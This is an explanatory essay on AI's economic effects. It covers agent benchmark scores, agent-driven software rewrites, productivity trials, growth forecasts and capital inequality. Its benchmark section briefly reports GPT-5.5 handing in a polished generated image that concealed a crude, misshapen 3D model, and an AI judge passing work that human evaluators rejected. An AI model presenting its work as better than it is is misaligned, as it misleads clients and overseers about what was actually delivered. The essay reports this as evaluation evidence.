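At first the agents failed badly. Evaluators judged 46% of the AI work they analysed to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete. One agent delivered eight seconds of video to a client who wanted eight minutes. The table gives later scores from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

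| Date | Agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score, 16.1%. The difference hardly matters, because with 240 projects, chance alone could move a score of 41.3% by about six points either way. But the increase from 6 completed projects to 99 is far too large to be due to chance.

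Part of the rise comes from giving the agents more time, tools and feedback. In 2025 a session normally lasted an hour at most, and no agent spent more than $30 on a project. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. An employer would presumably provide the same things, so the later scores are a better guide to what AI can do, and the early ones probably understated the models' ability.

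Failed attempts still add to the cost of each accepted project. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt had reached that limit, each accepted project would have cost $150 / 0.158, or about $950, which is more than the professionals charged on average. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same limit, the cost falls to about $360. Most attempts stop short of the limit, so the true figures are lower, but they leave out the work the client must do to find out which attempts failed.

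Checking the work can take some skill. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. Only someone who opened the model would notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge in place of people, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. This is good evidence for the warning by Catalini and colleagues that AI is an unreliable check on AI, at least where checking requires operating professional software. However, the AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order.

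In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but in the index, an agent's success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. The agents still fail to transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician, yet they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A company therefore can't tell which of its work AI will take over first from how long the work takes people.

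### Work outside the index

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, open-ended roles, and anything that requires working in a team or talking with a client, such as project management and tutoring. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. An agent that completed every project in the index could therefore be worse than people at much ordinary office work.

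Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects in 2025. This omission makes AI look weaker than it is. They also excluded most legal work, but they did so to protect personal information, so we can't infer from its absence whether AI can do it.

The larger difficulty is that freelance projects are unusually easy to hand over, because someone has already decided what needs doing, written it down and gathered the files. An employee often has to do those things first, using local knowledge that Hanson thought people pick up from colleagues. A score of 41.3% is impressive for self-contained projects, but it does not measure the share of jobs, or even of computer-based jobs, that AI could now take over.

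### Two large programs rewritten by agents

Software companies have given AI much bigger projects than any in the index, with an engineer supervising. Two examples from 2026 are the rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot runtime. Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a free program that runs JavaScript code. The Copilot runtime is the software that runs GitHub's coding agents.

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
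|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size of new version | About 780,000 lines | Over 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Supervision | One engineer watching up to 64 agents | One lead engineer, with teammates reviewing |

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year. At $50 to $100 an hour, their pay would have been $300,000 to $600,000, so the AI cost between about a quarter and just over half as much. The gain in speed is far greater, and it avoids a common problem with rewriting a program by hand. Colleagues keep adding features to the old version in the meantime, and a job planned for nine months can take two years (The Pragmatic Engineer, *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*).

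Sumner spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate each feature of the old language into the new one, then tested the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent translated the code and two others checked it for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Early on, agents sharing a folder kept undoing one another's work, so Sumner had Claude change their instructions. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting the process when something went wrong.

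Rewriting a program suits AI especially well because the old version defines exactly what the new one should do. Bun also had tests that make over a million checks and work equally well in either language. The new version passed all of them before Sumner adopted it. Even so, 19 known faults got through, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, and a reviewer much like the writer could easily miss such mistakes.

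The 11 days also don't include all the work needed to release the new version to users. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that by 27 July, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a numbered release, its longest gap since at least 2022. The number of proposed changes from its AI account waiting for someone to accept or reject them had nearly doubled in 18 days, to 2,475. Lockwood suspects that publicity for Anthropic's products shaped the story, and Sumner, who works there, used an unreleased Anthropic model. But people were already relying on the Rust version, since Anthropic's own coding tool had been running on it since 17 June, according to Willison (2026).

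GitHub took longer partly because it replaced its program piece by piece. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 batches of changes and reports that the company kept publishing releases throughout. GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) describes this as true only in a narrow sense, because teammates built the parts that connect the program to other software and reviewed the work, although nobody read all 800,000 lines of code.

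In both cases, cheap AI labour led to work that no one would otherwise have done, so the projects do not amount to four or more engineers' jobs lost. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old program for ever.

### Trials of AI as an assistant

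Most employees use AI for parts of their jobs. Randomised trials are the best way to measure how much it helps, because chance decides who gets to use it. In an early trial, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), 453 professionals did short writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time than those without it, and the quality of their work was 18% higher.

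The benefits inside real companies have been harder to see. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 companies for six months, after researchers randomly chose who would get an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. By the second half of the trial, people who used the tool spent two fewer hours on email each week, about 5% of a working week. Saving that time raises a company's output only if someone finds a good use for it, and the researchers detected no change in how much other work people did or what kind.

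AI slowed some people down. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. AI was allowed on about half of the tasks, chosen at random. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

METR repeated the experiment with later tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. As people come to depend on AI, it gets harder to find a fair comparison group.

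*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of hands-on work by 153 beginners in a real laboratory. Access to AI did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. This fits the general finding that AI is weaker at physical work, but a beginner following written advice is a poor proxy for a robot that AI controls directly.

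All of these trials used models older than the ones that scored 15% or more on the Remote Labor Index. The trials are decent evidence about how slowly early AI tools changed office work, but much weaker evidence about agents that can complete a whole project, because each trial takes months and the agents have been improving faster than trials can be completed.

### Output, productivity and pay in the United States

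The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is close to the long-run growth of US income per person, and at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour of human work should be rising faster than this.

Total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), which attributes the latest upward revision partly to investment in AI. But building a data centre adds to output whether or not its AI ever does anything useful. The builders' wages and the American-made equipment count as soon as the work happens, as they would for a shopping centre. Imported chips don't count, so the boost is smaller than what companies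 spend. The 4.3% is also the pace of a single quarter, which can be far from the average for the year.

Employees' wages and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure is always lower than the two thirds economists often use for labour's share, because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work and divides by a total that includes some taxes and the wear on machines.

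Most models of automation predict that labour's share of income will fall, but it began falling long before companies had any AI worth using. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) suggested that the main cause up to then was probably that labour-intensive production had moved to other countries.

AI could also lower employees' share of income without replacing anybody. Suppose employees receive $51 of every $100 of income. If data centres then bring their owners an extra $3 while employment and wages stay the same, employees receive $51 out of $103, or 49.5%. To find out whether AI is replacing people, we need to look at the occupations where it is most useful.

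### Employment in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

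The pattern fits the idea that AI does junior work first. It holds after accounting for differences between firms, so a bad year at a few large employers can't explain it. But ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when US interest rates were rising sharply and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A company that wants fewer programmers usually starts by not recruiting new ones. The evidence is suggestive, and would be stronger if the gap kept widening in occupations that had no pandemic hiring boom.

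*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found much less in Denmark. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 1% on average earnings or hours. Beginners are a small part of the workforce, so an average can hide a drop in their hiring, and the Danish and American results don't necessarily conflict. Both studies predate the agents that scored well in 2026.

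### Strong results and ordinary statistics

Timing explains much of the difference between the tests and the national figures. The agent that scored 41.3% came out in November, so it had no effect on statistics for a quarter that ended in September. The best agent in July could do fewer than one freelance project in six. Companies also need time to decide what work to hand over and how to check it. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes how American factories took about four decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to change their layouts. Businesses should be able to adopt AI faster, since they mostly won't need new buildings of their own, but hardly any could reorganise within a few months.

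Some of the benefit may never show up in measured output. Bun is free, so a faster and more reliable version adds little to the official figures, however much time it saves programmers. Where output rises, the tasks that AI can't do may limit the gain, as nursing did in the clinic example.

Even rapid automation of one kind of work has a small effect on a whole economy. Suppose that projects like those in the index make up 5% of all paid work, an invented figure, and AI takes over 41% of them. That would free about 2% of the nation's working hours. If everyone affected found equally productive work, output would rise by roughly 2%, about as much as it does in an ordinary year. Spread over five years of gradual adoption, the gain would be 0.4 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from the normal ups and downs in productivity. If AI took over 41% of all paid work in the same five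 years, the effect would be obvious without statistical analysis.

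## Forecasts from experts, calibrated models and the public

Economists asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical work by 2030 still expected the US economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. In the most extreme scenario of a model from Anthropic, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 without any advance in robots. Forecasters also disagree about when such AI will arrive, but the gap between these figures comes mostly from different views of how it would affect the economy.

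### A survey of economists and AI experts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts worked at AI companies or on AI policy. Superforecasters are people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete, so the answers reflect more thought than those in an ordinary poll. But only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished it, and people willing to spend that long on a survey may not be typical.

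Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days and outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, while robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. This scenario is close to human-level AI, although the tasks not covered by "most" could still be bottlenecks. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

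The table gives each group's median forecasts. The last column shows the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which is now 62%.

| | Growth in the late 2040s, all things considered | Growth in the late 2040s, rapid scenario | Labour force participation in 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 55% |
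| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 58% |

Karger and colleagues summarise the experts' forecast for the rapid scenario as economic growth of about 4% a year. They attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and most of the rest to an ageing population. Both changes would be large, but the US economy grew this fast after the Second World War, and participation was this low before most women took paid work.

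The typical household would get a small part of the gain. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the economy of 2050 to be 25% larger than in their overall forecast, but the median household's income to be only 7% higher, at $100,000. They expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71%. AI experts forecast faster growth than the economists but a lower median income, $95,000.

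The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that businesses take decades to adopt a major technology. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little effect on growth by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s. Factories were slow to adapt to electricity, but human-level AI, unlike an electric motor, could help businesses reorganise to use it. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

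The odds given to slow progress look too high. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. By November 2026, the best agent was already completing about two fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, many of which take a professional more than a day. However, evidence of faster AI progress may not change the economic forecasts much. A separate panel gave the rapid scenario higher odds in February 2026, but its economic forecasts were similar.

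### Disagreement over effects

Karger and colleagues divided the spread in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 into four parts to find out whether experts disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve or about what capable AI would do.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
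| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects therefore accounts for about 50 times as much of the spread in forecasts as disagreement about AI progress. Individual forecasters' own uncertainty is larger than both.

Despite the 0.3% figure, economists disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect growth of about 3.3% in the rapid scenario and 2.3% otherwise. Moving from odds of 6.7% to 20% therefore raises expected growth by only 0.13 percentage points. If they thought rapid progress would bring 15% growth, the same change would add 1.7 points. The result is good evidence of what these economists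 believe, but it partly follows from their view that even very capable AI would have a limited effect on growth.

Some of the apparent disagreement about effects may also come from people imagining different kinds of AI. The scenarios combine office work with robotics, and respondents who imagined something different from the descriptions usually expected AI to get better at thinking faster and robots to improve more slowly.

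### Three scenarios from Anthropic

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute in September, show how much the answer depends on a few inputs. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios. In their model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. A rough version of the calculation is:

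productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work AI can affect × share of that work on which people use it × gain on each task

The last term is a natural logarithm, so 0.8 means that AI makes a task about 2.2 times as productive. In the extreme scenario, the result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%, close to the full model's 13.4%. Output rises by more than twice as much because investors also build more machines, data centres and other capital.

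| Assumptions for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Adoption matters as much as ability in this formula. If AI were as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it on only 20% of the work it could affect, the productivity gain would be about 5% instead of 14%. The Chicago survey described what AI could do and let respondents judge how widely people would use it, so an expectation of slow adoption may explain much of the economists' caution about 2030.

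The next table gives the results. GDP, wages and labour income are compared with the same economy without AI.

| Results for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth a year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
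| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

Total labour income hardly changes in the extreme scenario, even though the economy is a third larger. Suppose output without AI would be $100, of which workers receive $60. With AI, output is $132 and workers receive 45% of it:

0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60

Workers still get about $60 in total, while capital owners' income rises from $40 to about $72. Labour's share falls because machines take over 90% of the 30% of work that people do with AI, or 27% of all human work. That alone would cut the share from 60% to about 44%. The average wage rises by 9.7%, but fewer people have jobs, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

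Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less than they would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together, could make up the loss and still leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. They add that no country has made transfers on this scale in response to new technology.

### What the scenarios leave open

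The wage results are less certain than the fall in labour's share. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital rises by 3% when its rental price rises by 1%, and the average wage in their extreme scenario then ends up 9.7% above its level without AI. If the supply rises by only 1%, the wage ends up 9.2% below that level. If investors supply as much capital as anyone wants at the old price, the wage ends up 30% above it. Scarce capital hurts workers here as it did in the grain economy, where they did badly when AI workers outnumbered the available machines.

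Cognitive workers can suffer lower pay or higher unemployment, depending on how quickly their wages adjust. When wages adjust immediately, pay falls by 42% but only 2.6% of these workers are unemployed. When wages adjust very slowly, pay is slightly higher than without AI, but 24% are unemployed.

The model leaves out robots that could take over physical work, which is why electricians and nursing assistants do so well in the extreme scenario and the main reason the model stops at 2030. It also omits the feedback in which AI research speeds up further automation. Faster automation by self-improving AI can therefore be included only as a starting assumption, and the model can't produce the explosive growth that some models of AI research allow. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas, which Korinek and colleagues think is probably an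 underestimate.

According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the scenarios, some outside economists also questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Of these, 52% expect AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 39% expect it to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then. Another 40% think AI will never make such a discovery.

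The researchers converted people's answers about AI's abilities, use and effects on workers into inputs for the model. The median respondent expects AI to do six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40% of what it can do. The median respondent also expects a displaced worker to take about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result is GDP 8.6% above its level without AI and growth of 5.3% a year, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results runs from 3% to 19%.

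Most of these people would probably be surprised by the 5.3% growth figure, which they didn't forecast themselves. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly, the median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.4%. The surveys took place months apart and used different samples, but the gap suggests that people don't work out what their beliefs about AI would mean for the whole economy. The model may also exaggerate the growth those beliefs imply, since someone who thinks AI can do a task may still expect little change at work.

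The public and economists differ more sharply about policy. In the Chicago survey, 57% of the public but only 14% of economists supported a federal job guarantee. Among economists, 72% supported retraining for displaced workers. Economists predicted that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% sales tax, would have no effect on growth but reduce workforce participation.

### The case against double-digit growth

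Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer "probably not". They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but argue that it will affect growth only with "long and variable lags". They therefore consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4–5%. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

Most economists would consider this a bold forecast. At 4.5% a year, the economy would nearly double in 15 years, whereas at 2% it would grow by about a third. The baseline is also higher than the surveyed economists' forecast for the rapid scenario.

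The size of the baseline is plausible if AI mostly affects office work. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of 19% to 50% from making all cognitive work free. Spread over ten years and added to ordinary growth of 2%, that is growth of about 4% to 6% a year. The argument is weaker if robots also improve quickly, or if displaced office workers move easily into the jobs that remain.

Moll has bet on his view. The bet, described in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), is on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't be enough. Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 against such growth, while the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on it.

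At these odds, betting on such growth is worthwhile for someone who thinks its chance is above 20%. MacAskill's side may want a higher chance than that, because $40,000 would be worth less to them if growth had already made them much richer. The bet is also an imperfect test of Moll's forecast, because he would win the money if growth reached 12%, even though his forecast would have been wrong.

### What AI developers predict

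People who build AI often forecast much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei saying that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" mentions 30% a year and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year. That reading may be too strong, since two doublings in a decade would need only 15% a year.

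Developers also expect human-level AI soon. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all predicted AGI within five years. They set their own scenario in 2027, which they considered the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. By contrast, Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the median forecast for AI that outperforms people at every task was 2047.

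The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has changed its dates several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

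The change in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected such a system soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

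Their main new evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

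Both numbers are uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence. Anthropic's gains from reinforcement learning in late 2025 are another possible cause. The study is a good reason to take early dates more seriously, but the 80% is too uncertain to settle whether they are right.

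Other forecasters have also brought their dates forward. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many people remain sceptical. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think it could arrive as soon as 2027.

### When it arrives and what it does

An early date for a superhuman AI researcher doesn't by itself imply an early date for rapid economic growth. Such a system could transform software but be unable to repair a roof or look after a patient, so it would fall short of human-level AI as economists define it. Building factories and robots and changing people's habits would also take time, even if the AI designed the factories and robots quickly.

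In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) finds that forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1% to 30%. Some of this range reflects different expectations about AI's abilities. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but he was considering realistic near-term uses, so his estimate is of little help in predicting the effects of AI that can do every job.

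Large differences remain when forecasters assume that AI becomes highly capable.

| Forecast or model | What AI can do or does | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Economists in the Chicago survey | Surpasses people at most work by 2030 | 3.3% by 2030, 3.5% in the late 2040s |
| Moll and Imas | Advances explosively | 4–5% over the next 10–15 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 | 15.4% |
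| Potlogea and Ho | Has automated 30% of all tasks | Over 20% |

The last two figures come from models that assume rapid adoption or enormous investment, while the first two allow for more delay. These assumptions and the extent to which the remaining human tasks would limit output explain much of the difference. Forecasters could therefore agree on the date of human-level AI and still disagree about the economy. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists may be divided more by their starting beliefs than by their beliefs about AI.

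Repeated measurements of AI adoption could show which of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios the economy is closest to while GDP growth still looks ordinary. Their starting figures imply that people did about 1.4% of all work with AI in mid-2026. By mid-2027 that share would be about 2% in their modest scenario, 3% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. The starting figure is rough, because it combines records of how people use Anthropic's Claude with a survey of businesses, but later measurements made in the same way could still be compared with it.

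## Ownership, political power and daily life in an economy of AI workers

Economists can forecast how much an AI economy would produce without saying who would get the income. Today, someone who owns nothing can still sell their work. People have fairly similar amounts of work to sell because everyone has one brain and limited hours, but there is no such limit on how many chips or shares one person can own. If most income goes to the owners of hardware and software, a household's standard of living will depend mainly on what it owns, or on what owners and governments choose to give it.

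### Two households

In a hypothetical economy, output averages $100,000 per household, with 60% going to workers and 40% to the owners of capital. Output then triples while the workers' share falls to 10%. One household lives only on average wages. Another earns the same wages but also owns an average share of the country's capital, and keeps that share as the economy grows.

| Household | Wages | Income from capital | Total |
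|---|---|---|---|
| Wages only, before | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Wages only, after | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Wages and shares, before | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Wages and shares, after | $30,000 | $270,000 | $300,000 |

A much smaller stake would have prevented a loss. Income from any fixed fraction of the capital rises 6.75-fold, so a household that began with about $5,200 a year in share income would gain as much from its shares as it lost in wages.

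Most households own far less than the average. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the distribution of publicly traded shares among American households. The next table assumes that all capital in the example is distributed the same way and that wages are equal.

| Households | Share of capital | Average income before | Average income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $2.2 million | $14.6 million |
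| Next 9% | 39% | $233,000 | $1.2 million |
| Next 40% | 6% | $66,000 | $71,000 |
| Poorest half | 1% | $61,000 | $35,000 |

This exaggerates the inequality somewhat, because ownership of houses is less concentrated than ownership of shares. But Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house would gain much value from automation. For the price of a typical American house, a buyer could get over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the house's value comes from the building and from being near other people, neither of which helps to make robots.

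Assuming the tax didn't reduce output, an 11% tax on capital income would restore the wage-only household's income to $60,000. Tripling that income, so that it kept pace with the economy, would take a 56% tax. Preventing poverty would therefore require a much lower tax than preventing inequality from rising.

### Was Piketty right too early?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich built more machines, workers became scarce relative to machines, so wages rose and returns fell. Machines that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

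Small differences in saving would then compound. If two families start with equal wealth, and one's grows by 20% a year and the other's by 15%, the first will be about eight times as rich after 50 years. Rich families may also have better investments to choose from. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to bring in equipment for workers who have too little of it.

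Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient for US income before redistribution is now 0.42. Trammell and Patel suggest that it could reach 0.95 after full automation, even before differences in saving raised it further. They conclude that only a progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, could prevent extreme inequality.

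Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that capital's share could rise a lot but thinks it might stop at 70% or 80%. People stop adding capital once its annual return falls below the 3–5% they want for waiting plus the machines' loss in value. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so they might lose 30% of their value a year. This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share must reach zero. In the example, a labour share of 20% would keep wages at $60,000, and 30% would raise them to $90,000. But if Binder's estimate for automated heavy industry is roughly right, capital could earn about 70% a year after wear, far above what savers require, and accumulation would not stop until land or materials became scarce.

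Albrecht's stronger objection is that workers could end up paying a tax on capital. In the grain economy described earlier, 100 workers have 100 machines, the wage is two tonnes and each machine earns its owner one tonne. Suppose the government takes half of what machines earn, and owners let machines wear out until each remaining machine again earns them a tonne after tax. That leaves 35 machines and a wage of 1.41 tonnes. The tax raises 0.35 tonnes per worker, so even if workers receive all of it, each ends up with 1.77 tonnes instead of two.

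The objection is much weaker after full automation. If a worker and a machine can each grow grain alone, losing machines doesn't lower the wage. The main drawback is slower growth, and Trammell and Patel accept that the slowdown would be larger than it is today. In the earlier model of a fully automated economy, a tax that cut saving from 25% of output to 20% could reduce growth from 20% a year to 15%.

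Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, disagrees with technologists who think competition will make everything so cheap that nobody needs redistribution. He argues that relative prices are what matter. If robots and computing fall in price more than housing, energy and food, the latter become relatively more expensive. The $30,000 wage in the example already accounts for lower average prices, since output triples in real terms, but a household that spent most of it on rent could be worse off than the figure suggests.

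Competition between AI companies would lower their profits and help their customers, but it wouldn't give those customers any capital. In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people with neither valuable labour nor enough capital will starve in a free market unless someone supports them. He isn't troubled by inequality as such if everybody lives extremely well, though he thinks people are often right to fear the power that great wealth brings.

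### Four remedies

| Remedy | How it would work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Universal income | Everyone gets regular cash without conditions | Governments fund it poorly or let it fall behind growth |
| Broad ownership | Everyone gets a stake in companies or computing hardware | People sell their stakes, or the stakes miss the companies that grow most |
| Capital taxation | Governments take part of owners' wealth or income | Owners move their capital abroad or invest less |
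| Protected human jobs | Laws or customers reserve some work for people | Machines improve until few people will pay the difference |

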